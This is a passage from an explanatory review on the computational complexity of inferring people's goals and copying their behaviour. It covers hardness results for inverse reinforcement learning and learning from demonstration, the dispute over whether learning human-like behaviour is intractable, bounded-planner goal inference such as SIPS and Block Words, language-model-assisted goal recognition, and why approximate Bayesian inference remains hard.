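Xu and colleagues attribute the result to overfitting. They claim that the number of policies that could be optimal grows with the discount factor, from one at zero to nearly all close to 1, so a learner with a long horizon has more ways to fit the data by accident. This cannot be right as stated, because their definition allows rewards to depend on actions. Any policy is optimal at every discount factor, including zero, if the reward is one point for each action it prescribes and nothing for any other. The number of policies that could be optimal therefore never changes. Another part of their argument still favours shorter horizons, since errors in the estimated reward add up over more steps when the horizon is long. The experiments are better evidence than the theorem, but they cover only small grids and measure errors rather than running time.

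### Which parameters could make IRL tractable?

None of these works gives a parameterized analysis of IRL itself. Wareham's results for learning from demonstration cover policies learned without a reward. The results for planning nevertheless suggest where to look for tractable cases of IRL.

Checking a proposed reward can be fixed-parameter intractable even when the number of reward features, the length of the plan and the number of values per variable are all small. In the example of getting ready for a trip, the proposed reward has only one feature, a penalty for each step until the goal. Checking it is still as hard as finding a short plan, even if every variable has only two values.

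A short horizon does help if there are also few actions and each has few possible outcomes. Suppose the office worker has four actions with two outcomes each and plans five steps ahead. From any situation, at most 8⁵ = 32,768 sequences of actions and outcomes can follow, so the observer can write out the whole tree, even if there are a billion states. She gives each point in the tree an unknown value and requires it to be at least as large as the value of every action available there. She also requires the value at the start to equal what his own behaviour earns. All these conditions are linear if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so she can again use a linear program. Its size grows exponentially with the horizon but only in proportion to the number of features.

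A reward function may also be easier to compute if a person's life divides into separate areas. Bäckström and colleagues cite a result by Hubie Chen and Omer Giménez that planning takes polynomial time if the variables fall into groups of limited size that do not affect one another. If the reward is also a sum with one term for each group, and acting in one area never takes time or money from another, an observer could infer each term separately.

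The planning horizon is the easiest of these restrictions for a designer to impose, but people plan further ahead for some things than for others. If an algorithm models people as planning only a month ahead, it will infer that someone saving for retirement enjoys having money in the bank.

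## Is copying behaviour easier than inferring goals?

Wareham proved that even a simple version of learning from demonstration, the roboticists' term for copying behaviour, is NP-hard. This is so although the machine doesn't need a list of possible goals, a model of how the person plans, or knowledge of where the person's other options would have led. A machine that copied the saver's habits, for example, would put money aside every month without needing to know why.

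### Rules for getting dressed

In Wareham's model, a situation is a set of features. In his example, the weather can be rainy, cold, sunny or windy, in any combination, and the machine can choose to wear a raincoat, a sweater, sunglasses or a wingsuit. A demonstration is a series of situations, each paired with an action. It is positive if the machine should take those actions and negative if it should avoid them.

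The machine has to find a policy, which here is a set of rules such as "if it is cold, wear a sweater". A rule applies whenever all the features in its condition are present, whatever else is present. If no rule applies, the policy produces no action.

Suppose someone wears a raincoat on a rainy day, a sweater on a cold day, sunglasses on a sunny day and a wingsuit on a windy day. A policy of four rules, each based on one feature of the weather, reproduces this behaviour. But all the rules that apply in a recorded situation must agree, so the policy fails if another demonstration shows the person wearing a wingsuit on a day that is both cold and windy. The rule for cold days prescribes a sweater, while the rule for windy days prescribes a wingsuit.

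The input also limits the number of rules and the number of features in each rule. The task is to find a policy within these limits that fits all the demonstrations, or to report that none exists.

### Five days in a coat

Wareham's proof is a reduction from Dominating Set, the problem of posting k guards in a museum so that every junction has a guard or is next to one. For example, a museum might have five junctions in a row, A to E, with a corridor joining each to the next. The reduction assigns a kind of weather to each junction. For each junction, it also records a day when the person wore a coat and which had the kinds of weather assigned to that junction and its neighbours.

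| Junction | Its weather | Weather on the recorded day |
|---|---|---|
| A | Rain | Rain, wind |
| B | Wind | Rain, wind, cold |
| C | Cold | Wind, cold, darkness |
| D | Darkness | Cold, darkness, snow |
| E | Snow | Darkness, snow |

The rules "if it is windy, wear a coat" and "if it is dark, wear a coat" fit all five days. Similarly, guards at B and D are enough for the museum. A single one-feature rule can't fit the record because no kind of weather occurred on all five days, just as no junction is next to all the others. In any museum, a one-feature rule covers exactly the days whose junctions the corresponding guard would protect, so k rules fit the record exactly when k guards are enough. Naming more features in a rule doesn't help, because the rule then applies on fewer days.

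The one loophole is the rule "always wear a coat", which names no features, but Wareham's count of the possible rules leaves it out. The proof would still work without this exclusion if we added a negative demonstration in which none of the five kinds of weather is present and the machine should not wear a coat.

### Which restrictions help?

Wareham examined seven parameters: the number of features, the number of actions, the number of demonstrations, the length of the longest demonstration, the maximum number of features present in any recorded situation, the number of rules, and the number of features per rule.

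| What stays small | Fixed-parameter tractable? |
|---|---|
| Actions, rules, features per rule, and either the number or the length of demonstrations | No |
| Actions, features per situation, features per rule, and either the number or the length of demonstrations | No |
| Features and actions | Yes |
| Actions, number of demonstrations, length of demonstrations, and features per situation | Yes |

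The result in the first row holds even with one action, one feature per rule and a single demonstration. The five days in a coat can be five one-day demonstrations or one five-day demonstration, because the order of the days doesn't affect the policy. The result in the second row holds even if each situation has at most four features, because Dominating Set is still NP-hard when each junction has at most three corridors.

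For the tractable cases, Wareham's algorithm tests every possible policy. With five features and one action, there are 31 possible rules and about two billion policies. With ten features, there are 1,023 rules and about 9 × 10³⁰⁷ policies. The algorithm proves that these cases are fixed-parameter tractable, but the number of policies makes it impractical.

Wareham's intractability map settles 70 of the 127 possible sets of parameters. (The second row settles one more, which the map leaves blank: actions, features per situation and features per rule.) He considered it a very important open question whether any of the four parameters in the last row could be dropped. In fact two of them can, and three short arguments complete the map:

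- **A small number of features is enough by itself.** With five features there are only 32 possible situations. A policy never needs an action that the person did not take in one of them, so the number of useful actions is small too.
- **A small number of short demonstrations is enough.** All that matters about a feature is in which of the recorded steps it was present. Ten steps allow at most 1,024 patterns, and the machine can discard all but one of the features that share a pattern.
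- **A small number of rules is enough if each situation has few features.** The machine picks a recorded situation that no rule covers yet. If the situation has four features, only 15 rules could cover it, so the machine tries each in turn and then moves on to the next uncovered situation. With at most five rules, this gives at most 15⁵ = 759,375 policies, however many features and days there are in total.

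So 92 of the 127 sets are tractable and the other 35 are not. The third argument, which uses the same branching trick as the algorithm for Vertex Cover, gives the most practical method. It works when a person's behaviour follows a few rules and each situation has only a few noteworthy features.

### How much of the difficulty comes from wanting a small policy?

The problem is easy without the limits on the policy. The machine can write a separate rule for each recorded situation, listing every feature present. If any policy fits the record, this one does, because a rule with more features applies in fewer situations and so causes fewer conflicts. Checking a record of 1,000 days for conflicts takes fewer than a million comparisons.

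Either limit alone makes the problem hard. The museum example needs only the limit on the number of rules. If only the number of features per rule is limited, the machine may have to find a few features that distinguish a day when it should wear a coat from every day when it should not, which is the Hitting Set puzzle.

Wareham justifies the limits by noting that some robots have little memory. He also proved that it is hard even to find a policy close to the smallest possible size. Besides saving memory, small policies apply to more new situations. On a day that is windy but otherwise mild, the two-rule policy prescribes a coat, while the policy with a rule for each recorded day prescribes nothing. But the small policy can be wrong, since it also prescribes a coat on a warm summer night. A machine could instead do whatever the person did on the most similar recorded day. This is quick to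 compute, but nothing guarantees that the person would do the same on the new day.

Limits on a policy also make it hard to update. Suppose all five days in a coat were workdays, and the machine covers them with the rule "on workdays, wear a coat", leaving two rules to spare. Then the person wears a suit instead of a coat to a workday office party. The rule no longer works, because it also applies to the party. If the machine can change or delete rules but not add any, it needs one of its three rules for the party and must cover the five days in a coat with the other two. A single exception means it now has to solve the museum puzzle. Wareham proved that updating a policy is NP-hard whether or not the machine still has the earlier demonstrations.

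Many practical systems learn from continuous measurements and use other kinds of policies, such as decision trees. Wareham acknowledges that his results don't apply to them directly, unless a system's task includes his problem as a special case.

### Can any method learn to behave like a person?

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, made a much broader claim. They argued that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable for every method, including methods that nobody has invented yet.

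They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can record as many examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them. The examples contain no errors, and she can use any learning method. She has to find a program, no longer than a given limit, that behaves like a person slightly more often than chance:

Pr(A(s) ∈ Bₛ) ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation drawn at random, n is the length of its description, A(s) is what the program does in it, Bₛ is the set of things a person might do in it, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. The margin ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. If there are ten possible behaviours and a person might show two of them, a random guess is right 20% of the time, so a program that is right 21% of the time could pass. The learning method may fail on most attempts, provided its probability of success also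 does not shrink too fast.

The proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets random bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1. She knows that either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program predicts them noticeably better than a coin toss. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that deciding which is true is intractable.

Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could apply it to the puzzle by treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviour. She would run the method many times and test each resulting program on new examples. About 2,400 examples are enough to distinguish a program that is right 55% of the time from one that is right 50% of the time, with at most a 5% risk of error either way. At least one run will almost certainly produce a program that beats chance if a perfect program exists, and no run can if none exists.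 The method would therefore solve the puzzle quickly. Since the puzzle has no fast solution, no such method can exist.

van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that does not even approximate human behaviour. They argue that engineers cannot escape this by building models of separate abilities and combining them, because that would be a fast way to solve the whole problem.

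### Is the theorem about people?

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (AGI is artificial general intelligence), Guerzhoy (2024) objects that the proof concerns a different problem from Dr. Ingenia's. Dr. Ingenia needs a method that works on records of human behaviour, but the proof requires one that works on any examples a fast program could generate, and the strings in Hirahara's puzzle need not resemble human behaviour.

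To show how much this matters, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The proof works just as well, so it would show that computers cannot learn to classify these photographs, although they have done so successfully since 2012. It would even apply to learning whether a picture is brighter than a fixed level, which is trivial. The proof really shows that some behaviour that is easy to generate is hard to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984.

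One could try to repair the proof by noting that people can do calculations, such as encrypting a message, whose results are hard to predict from examples. Guerzhoy replies that people would usually need pen and paper for this. If the record includes their intermediate steps, learning may be easy. If it leaves out a secret key, it is no surprise that nobody can predict the result. A repaired proof would also need to define human behaviour mathematically and rule out methods with built-in assumptions that suit it, just as some neural networks have built-in assumptions that suit images.

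The objection is convincing. The proof that inferring several goals is NP-hard does not show that ordinary evenings are hard to interpret, and this theorem has the same gap. The gap also undermines the claim by van Rooij and colleagues that their theorem gives a lower bound on the real difficulty. They made the engineer's problem easier by giving her perfect data, but they also made it harder by requiring her to cope with every possible source of data.

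The theorem still rules out a method that could copy every conceivable agent. Provided that secure encryption is possible, this limit would remain even if the machine could store a policy of any size, unlike the difficulty in Wareham's model. Wareham tests a policy only on the recorded situations, but Dr. Ingenia's program must also handle new ones. With 100 yes-or-no features there are about 10³⁰ possible situations, so nearly all of those the program encounters will be missing from the record.

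Both sides have kept their positions. The objection appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had also published the theorem. Van Rooij again used complexity theory to counter what she regards as hype about AI in *Computational complexity for hype immunity* (2026). According to Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij and Guest have also warned psychologists against replacing human thinking with AI systems in research.

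Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, argues from evolution that if producing beings with human-level language is intractable, then either P = NP or such beings appeared on Earth by an exponentially unlikely accident. But a proof that the general problem is hard does not imply that one of these is true, because evolution had to succeed in only one case, which may have been easy.

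A learner may also do well without working out how the data arose. In *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, Fortnow models machine learning as producing probabilities that are quick to compute, even when the process behind the data is more complex. For example, a machine that cannot work out how someone generates passwords can still learn that the passwords look random.

### What copying saves and what it loses

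Copying saves most when situations repeat themselves. To copy the office worker's Monday and Tuesday, a machine needs only two rules: go to office dinners and turn down parties. It does not have to solve the logic puzzle about what he wants, even if he has hundreds of wants instead of five. It also avoids the planning problems that make reward inference hard when there are too many states to list. (With few enough states, there is less to avoid, because linear inequalities already make rewards easy to compute.)

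But suppose a friend invites him to a late concert on Thursday, and he would go only if he wants to meet new people and does not want more sleep. His colleague can work out that 4 of the 24 combinations of wants that fit his behaviour so far meet both conditions, so she gives a probability of 1/6 that he will go. The copying machine has no rule for concerts. It could treat the concert like the dinner or like the party, but his behaviour on those two evenings gives it no reason to prefer either.

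A machine could match the predictions of a colleague who infers a person's goals without representing any goals itself, but in general it would face the same computational problem. If a new choice depends on a single want, predicting that choice means computing the probability that the person has that want, which is as hard as finding a complete combination of wants that explains his past behaviour. Copying therefore avoids the difficulty of inferring goals only where the person's past behaviour is a good guide to what he will do next.

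Even a machine that copies a person perfectly may not help them much. If it copied the boy in the kitchen, it would put the sour apple aside and eat the candy bar instead of giving it to him. It could copy a good helper instead, but then it would have to learn how the helper responds to many different people and goals. In the house-building experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, people found the assistant that imitated a human expert much less helpful than the one that estimated what they were trying to build.

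## What if the person plans imperfectly and could want almost anything?

Unlike copying, inverse planning requires simulating how the person would pursue a candidate goal, then repeating the simulation for every other candidate. This took little computation in Baker and colleagues' maze, which had only 153 squares and three marked destinations. But ten lettered blocks can be stacked into towers in about 59 million ways. To infer which word someone is spelling with them, the planning method in Baker's thesis would have to update a value for every arrangement many times for each possible word.

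### Planners who stop early

The person will never reach most of those arrangements, or even think about them. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, used this fact to cut the first cost. The agent in Baker's model knows the cost of every route and sometimes takes a worse step by accident. The agent in the new model plans a little way ahead, acts on the plan and then plans again:

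1. It draws a search budget at random, which is the number of situations it will examine before it stops. With the settings in most of the experiments, the average is 38.
2. It searches outwards from its current situation. It prefers situations where the steps needed to get there and the estimated steps from there to the goal add up to a small number, but it chooses partly at random.
3. When the budget runs out, it adopts the route to the last situation it chose.
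4. It follows this route, and plans again only if the route ends or something unexpected happens.

Suppose the office worker sets out for a party, turns round after two streets, and sets out again with a bottle of wine. If his goal never changed, the older model has to treat every step back towards his house as a separate accident. In the new model he made one mistake, which was to forget the wine when he planned. A limited search budget also differs from a short planning horizon. Someone with a limited budget can still save for retirement, because money in the bank looks like progress towards it, so the observer has no need to suppose that he enjoys the bank balance itself. (She does have to assume how well he plans, since behaviour alone cannot separate a poor planner from a person with unusual wants.)

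The inference algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), keeps a collection of guesses, each of which pairs a goal with a partial plan for reaching it.

1. At the start, it draws goals according to their prior probabilities and gives every guess the same weight.
2. When a new observation arrives, it runs the planner for any guess whose plan has run out or no longer fits the situation it predicted. The other guesses need no new planning.
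3. It multiplies the weight of each guess by the probability of the observation if the person were following that plan.
4. If a few guesses come to hold most of the weight, it redraws the whole collection in proportion to the weights. Good guesses multiply and poor ones disappear.
5. It can then alter some guesses, either by substituting a goal that looks close to the person's current situation or by replanning from the moment when the predicted route parted from the real one. This allows a discarded goal to return.

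Most of the saving comes from the second step, because the observer plans only as far ahead as the person has planned.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with two versions of Bayesian IRL, which computes the best action in each situation for every possible goal. The ordinary version updated randomly chosen situations, up to 250,000 times. The "oracle" version was given the person's whole route in advance, which no observer could have in real time, and concentrated its updates on the situations along that route. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the route, and the average computing time per observed step.

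| Task | Goals | Situations | SIPS | Bayesian IRL | Oracle version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi | 3 | 125 | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.16 s | 86%, 0.12 s |
| Fetching a gem from behind locked doors | 3 | about 10⁵ | 74%, 0.86 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7.0 s |
| Spelling a word with blocks | 5 | about 10⁵ | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2.1 s |
| Attacking computer servers | 20 | about 10³⁰ | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6.0 s |

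Ordinary Bayesian IRL did best in the tiny taxi world, but in the gem and server tasks it did no better than picking a goal at random. SIPS also came closer to human judgment. Eight people watched ten routes in the gem task, and their ratings correlated at 0.89 with SIPS's ratings and at 0.51 with the oracle version's. On one route the agent fetched a key, then turned back for a second key needed for a different gem. The oracle version kept favouring the first gem, because a model with random slips makes it fairly probable that an agent will undo what it has just done.

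The imperfect routes in the table came from the same model of planning that SIPS assumes, which gave SIPS an advantage. With routes from five real people, it ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the gem task and 73% in the block task. Its accuracy in the block task fell from 87% to 43% when the simulated agents estimated their distance from the goal more crudely than SIPS assumes.

These results are from 2020 and cover problems with at most 20 goals. SIPS needed less computation to test each guess, but it still used ten guesses for every possible goal, so the number of guesses grew in proportion to the number of goals.

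### The cost of a long list

*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, the 2024 study that returned to this problem, uses a simpler planner that examines at most B situations at each step and searches without random choices. Simulating it for one goal over T observed actions therefore takes at most B × T search steps. With C candidate goals, exact inference takes at most

C × B × T

search steps. If someone could be spelling any of 800 words, B is 100 and the observer sees ten actions, the total is 800,000. Updating the value of all 59 million arrangements just once for each word would take about 47 billion.

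This reduction in computation is compatible with the earlier result that checking a proposed reward can be as hard as planning. In the example of getting ready for a trip, the observer had to know whether any quicker plan existed. Here she only has to know what a person with limited computation would have found, and working that out takes her about as much computation as it took him.

The formula is linear in C, so twice as many candidates take twice as long. That would be reassuring if C were a natural measure of the size of the problem, but with several goal variables C can be as large as g to the power |G|. In the 2024 study, exact inference on a laptop took 7.3 seconds per action with at most 807 words, or at least nine milliseconds per word. At nine milliseconds per candidate:

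| Yes-or-no wants | Candidate goals | Time per observed action |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 9 seconds |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2.6 hours |
| 40 | about 1.1 × 10¹² | more than 300 years |

Halving the search budget would make room for just one more want.

Spelling words is manageable only because an English dictionary limits the possibilities, and there is no comparable list of the things people want. Ten different letters can form about 2.6 million strings of three to eight letters, but no scenario in the study allowed more than 807 words.

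### Guessing a word from a few blocks

The study used a game called Block Words. An agent stacks lettered blocks into a tower that spells a word from top to bottom, and observers try to guess the word before it is complete. The 100 participants knew only that it was an English word of three to eight letters. Each watched eight of the 16 scenarios, which paused several times so that they could add or remove guesses on a list. A correct word earned ten cents divided by the number of guesses on the list, so longer lists reduced the reward.

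The scenarios allowed between 145 and 807 words, but few people could have gone through them all. The study's model avoids this too, by proposing a few words and then filtering them:

1. It looks at the tower that the agent has just added to and completes it into a word, using statistics about which letters tend to follow one another. If the tower looks nothing like part of a word, the model considers whether the agent moved a block to reach one underneath.
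2. It simulates how a planner would have spelled each proposed word from the start. The word's weight is its prior probability times the probability of the observed actions, divided by the probability of proposing it. The division prevents a word from gaining weight merely because it comes to mind easily.
3. It updates the weights of its earlier guesses in light of the latest action.
4. It redraws the collection according to the weights, keeping at most N guesses.

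Suppose the agent puts I on top of N and K, so that the model proposes "pink". The agent then picks up T and puts it on P. This would be a strange move if the goal were "pink", because the agent would have to lift T off and put it down before it could use P. At the study's noise setting (β = 1), two wasted moves make the action about 7.4 times less probable than putting T on the table. The action is therefore evidence against "pink", even though the letters still suggest it.

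The study measured the overlap between the model's guesses and people's by dividing the probability they share by the total probability they cover together. If one observer guesses only "pink" and another gives "pink" and "ink" equal chances, the overlap is one third. The table compares the full method with exact inference over every possible word and with proposals unfiltered by a planner. The full method and the unfiltered proposals both rely on sampling, and used between two and 50 guesses.

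| Method | Overlap with people's guesses | Average probability given to the true word | Time per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference | 0.31 | 0.15 | 7.3 s |
| Proposals and filtering | 0.33–0.36 | 0.17–0.18 | 0.08–0.95 s |
| Proposals alone | 0.30–0.32 | 0.14–0.15 | 0.0004–0.003 s |

The overall differences in overlap are small, and every method scores below the 0.44 that the study found between random halves of the participants. Scenarios where the methods give different answers are more informative. When an action ruled out an obvious completion, as with "pink", both people and the full method were considerably more accurate than proposals alone, which suggests that people check whether a guess explains what they saw. Proposals explain other scenarios better than an exhaustive search does, because people quickly settled on words that completed the first few letters while exact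 inference remained uncertain.

Exact inference gave the true word a lower probability than the sampling method did. It computes exactly what the model implies, and the model spreads probability over hundreds of words. The sampling method's proposals probably help by concentrating on words that continue the latest tower, which is often the one the agent is building. Extra guesses made the results steadier from run to run but hardly more accurate on average. A better search method for the simulated planner helped more, raising the true word's probability to as much as 0.20.

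### Mistakes that people make too

In some scenarios, the first moves seemed to spell one word but only prepared for another. Participants kept guessing "atom" and "custom" after such a false start, and so did the model when it held only two guesses at a time. With more guesses, the model recovered sooner than people did because it proposes new words after every action, whereas people may look for new ones only when their old guesses fail.

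In another scenario the word was "chump", and the moves made "jump" and "hump" look likely. Most participants did not think of "chump" until the last step, and the model with two guesses usually missed it too. Exact inference gave it a noticeable probability two steps earlier, although its prior probability was low. Evidence can overcome a low prior only if the word is among the guesses.

These shared mistakes give psychologists a reason to believe the model, but they are less welcome to engineers, because a machine that misjudges human goals the way people do will be wrong in the cases where people most need to correct one another.

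### Language models as a source of goals

Letter statistics can complete a word but not a plan for an evening. Several recent systems therefore suggest what someone might be thinking or trying to do by using a language model trained on text about many people and their reasons. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses one for nearly every step of inverse planning. The language model proposes a few values for each unknown, estimates the probabilities that link them, and selects which unknowns to include.

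In one example, a barista fills a pitcher with oat milk because a customer asked for it. A colleague swaps it for almond milk while the barista is busy, and the barista then makes the cappuccino. At first the system models only her possible beliefs, and assigns equal probability to oat and almond milk. Because that leaves her belief uncertain, the system adds her goal and actions to the model. She wants to serve oat milk and goes ahead with the cappuccino, so the probability that she believes the pitcher holds oat milk rises to 0.9.

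Using the language model GPT-4o, AutoToM answered 82% correctly across five sets of questions about people's minds. GPT-4o alone scored 63%, and the best reasoning model in the comparison scored 74%. The gaps were wider on questions about people's goals in household scenes, where AutoToM scored 69%, GPT-4o 32% and the best of the other methods 51%. AutoToM also guided a simulated helper that had to work out which chore another agent was doing, such as setting the table or washing dishes. By the study's measure of speedup, the chores took 27.7% less time with AutoToM, compared with 6.8% less with GPT-4o's guesses and 6.3% less with random ones.

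*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) gives the language model a smaller role. The language model translates a description and pictures of a scene into a formal model, including the possible goals, and an extended version of SIPS then does the inference. In one task, people watched a student walk around a campus and judged which food truck the student wanted. The system's answers had a correlation of 0.75 with people's judgments, compared with 0.45 for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. When the language model had to draw the conclusions itself from the same formal model, the correlation was 0.19. O3 did better than the system in at least one of five versions of the gem task, where its correlations ranged from 0.52 to 0.81 and the system's from 0.74 to 0.79. O3 did worst when a new rule allowed the agent to reuse its keys.

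Language models differ in how well they can weigh the candidates without such help. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on four standard planning problems, giving them lists of candidate goals and some or all of an agent's actions. It compared the models with a program that computes which actions each goal requires and counts how many of them the agent has taken. An answer counted as correct if the method ranked the true goal first or tied for first.

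| Method | Correct with 10% of actions | Correct with all actions |
|---|---|---|
| Counting required actions | 45% | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 45% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3% | 25% |

GPT-OSS-20B led at first partly because it covered more possibilities, listing 4.9 goals on average compared with the counting program's 1.3. GPT-4o did almost no better when shown ten times as many actions. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it relied on its prior expectations and failed to combine the evidence. But they required the models to give their scores before explaining them, so it is unclear how much better the models would do if they could reason first.

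Language models can also supply other parts of the inference. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), a language model writes short programs that might describe a person's habits, and Bayes' rule is used to weight them by the person's behaviour. Running these programs replaces simulated planning, so this approach reduces both kinds of computation. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) uses language models to propose what else the person could have done, because what a choice reveals depends on the alternatives. An observer who overlooks an alternative may misread the choice even if she has thought of the right goal.

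### When nobody proposes the true goal

Most of these tests provide little evidence about whether a language model would think of the right goal. Gusmão and colleagues supplied the candidates, and the instructions in the gem task named the gems. AutoToM's question sets include multiple-choice questions, which list the correct answer among the options. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) describes a system that generates its own hypotheses about preferences, but its second study gives every method the same fixed set so that the results are comparable. The household test is closer to real use, though it covers only four kinds of chore.

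A system can easily fail to propose the person's true goal. If each proposal has a 1% chance of being right, and the system makes ten independent proposals after each of ten actions, it will miss the goal 37% of the time. If the chance is 0.1%, it will miss the goal 90% of the time.

The system may then be confidently wrong, because the probabilities of the goals on its list still add up to 1. Suppose the office worker's colleague has two explanations for five choices he made. The first gives his behaviour a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the second 1 in 100,000. If she thought them equally likely beforehand, she will now be 91% sure of the first. But if he had four options each time, random choice would have produced the same behaviour about 1 time in 1,000. Both of her explanations are therefore poor, which she can't tell from the 91% alone.

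AutoToM stops and accepts an answer when the remaining uncertainty, plus a small penalty for each unknown in the model, is no greater than the uncertainty of an even choice between two options. An answer with 90% of the probability easily passes if the model is small. But the rule measures how clearly one candidate beats the others, so a list that omits the true goal can pass, just as a complete one can.

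One remedy is to include "something else" as a candidate. Suppose the colleague gives it a prior probability of 10% and assumes that, in that case, the person chooses at random. Its probability then rises to 66%, while her best explanation gets 31%, so she knows to look for more ideas. A system could similarly use its language model to propose new goals whenever all the current ones make the person's behaviour improbable.

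This works only if the missing goal leads to behaviour that the listed goals explain badly. An observer who has thought of "hump" but not of "chump" sees the agent place U, M and P and then put H on top, as she expected. She notices nothing wrong until the agent reaches for the C, and by then there is hardly anything left to help with.

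## Do approximation and typical cases escape the hardness results?

The model of Block Words keeps track of only a few words at a time, yet it performs about as well as exact inference. Many Bayesian cognitive scientists similarly answer the hardness results by arguing that the mind doesn't have to find the most probable explanation, because it can draw samples, use rules of thumb or settle for a good enough answer. *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference* (Kwisthout and van Rooij, 2013) traces this defence to Nick Chater and Adam Sanborn, among others.

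The defence assumes that a roughly right answer is easier to find than the best one, and for some NP-hard problems it is. To watch every corridor of a museum with at most twice as many guards as necessary, pick any unwatched corridor, post a guard at both ends, and repeat. The corridors picked share no junctions, so even the best solution needs a separate guard for each of them. But Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011), in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, pointed out that nobody can assume this of Bayesian inference, where approximation is usually NP-hard too. The exact result depends on what "approximately right" means:

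| Meaning | What no polynomial-time algorithm can always do | Unless |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly as probable | Come within a fixed factor of the best probability | P = NP |
| Nearly the same goals | Give the value of even one goal in the best explanation | P = NP |
| Near the top of the ranking | Find one of the m best explanations, for a fixed m | P = NP |
| Right with high probability | Find the best explanation with probability 2/3 | BPP contains NP |
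| Right on most inputs | Err on only polynomially many inputs of each length | P = NP |

Wareham proved the last row for learning from demonstration. The others concern the most probable explanation.

### Nearly as probable

Ashraf Abdelbar and Sandra Hedetniemi proved the result in the first row in 1998. According to Kwisthout, it holds even if every variable has two values and depends directly on at most three others. The office worker example shows why, because when his choices correspond to a logic formula, any combination of wants that violates a clause has probability zero. An explanation with even a millionth of the best one's probability must therefore satisfy every clause, so finding it solves the puzzle.

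Approximation stays hard even without zero probabilities. Suppose the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, as in the earlier noisy version, and his colleague sees him make every choice four times. The record is then at least 9⁴ = 6,561 times less probable under wants that violate a clause than under wants that satisfy every clause. So if the formula has a solution, any explanation within a factor of 1,000 of the best is a solution. Abdelbar, Hedetniemi and Hedetniemi, in *Complexity of approximating MAPs for belief networks with bounded probabilities*, proved more generally that approximating the best explanation is NP-hard even when all the probabilities in the network are bounded away from zero.

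Finding a guess whose probability is within a fixed margin of the best is easier than finding one within a fixed factor, but it is of little use. If the colleague starts with no idea about 20 yes-or-no wants, every combination has a joint probability below one in a million, so any guess is within a millionth of the best.

She could also accept any explanation whose probability exceeds some threshold. Kwisthout states that this is NP-hard for every threshold above zero. That cannot be right for joint probabilities if the threshold is a constant, because the search that drops improbable partial combinations finds every explanation above the threshold in polynomial time. The claim is essentially correct for posterior probabilities, as the earlier case of formulas with exactly one solution shows.

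### Nearly the same goals

An explanation can be nearly as probable as the best one and disagree with it about every preference. Suppose we don't know whether the office worker wants to please his boss, get more sleep, or save money. He goes to an office dinner, leaves halfway through, and takes the bus home. If he wanted to please his boss but didn't care about sleep, he would have stayed to the end. If he wanted sleep but didn't care about pleasing his boss, he would not have come. So he wants both or neither. A taxi would get him to bed sooner and walking would be free, so he takes the bus if he wants both sleep and money or neither. Two explanations therefore fit his behavior, one in which he has all three wants and one in which he has none.

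Say that each of these two actions has probability 0.9 when the wants it depends on are alike and 0.05 when they differ, and that his colleague gave each want a probability of 0.51 beforehand. Three of the eight possible explanations are:

| Explanation | Probability given what she saw | Wants on which it agrees with the best |
|---|---|---|
| He has all three wants | 0.48 | 3 |
| He has none of them | 0.42 | 0 |
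| He wants sleep and money, but not to please his boss | 0.03 | 2 |

If he does want all three things, a friend who accepts the second explanation might keep him out late at an expensive restaurant on the night of the boss's birthday. The third explanation would mislead the friend much less, although it is about 19 times less probable than the best explanation. Kwisthout and van Rooij therefore treat closeness in probability and closeness in content as separate kinds of approximation, neither of which implies the other.

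The evidence in this example is also poor, since even the best explanation is less than 50% likely to be true. A careful observer would ask for several explanations instead of one. Kwisthout describes an algorithm that finds the k best explanations in time proportional to k if treewidth is low and each variable has few values. In arbitrary networks, finding even one of the m best explanations is also NP-hard. The proof adds variables that affect nothing. For example, if every explanation must also specify the results of three irrelevant coin tosses, the eight best explanations may all describe the same wants.

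Finding goals that resemble the best explanation is also no easier than finding the explanation itself. Kwisthout reports that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can determine the value of even one variable in the best explanation. If the colleague had a fast method that always identified one want and correctly determined whether the best explanation includes it, she could treat that want as known and repeat the method until she had the whole explanation.

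The formal version of this result is stronger, but it claims too much. It states that finding an answer that matches the best one on at least one variable is NP-hard. But someone guessing each of 20 wants by coin toss has less than a one in a million chance of getting them all wrong. The difficulty is that she can't tell which of her guesses are right.

### Right with high probability, or on most inputs

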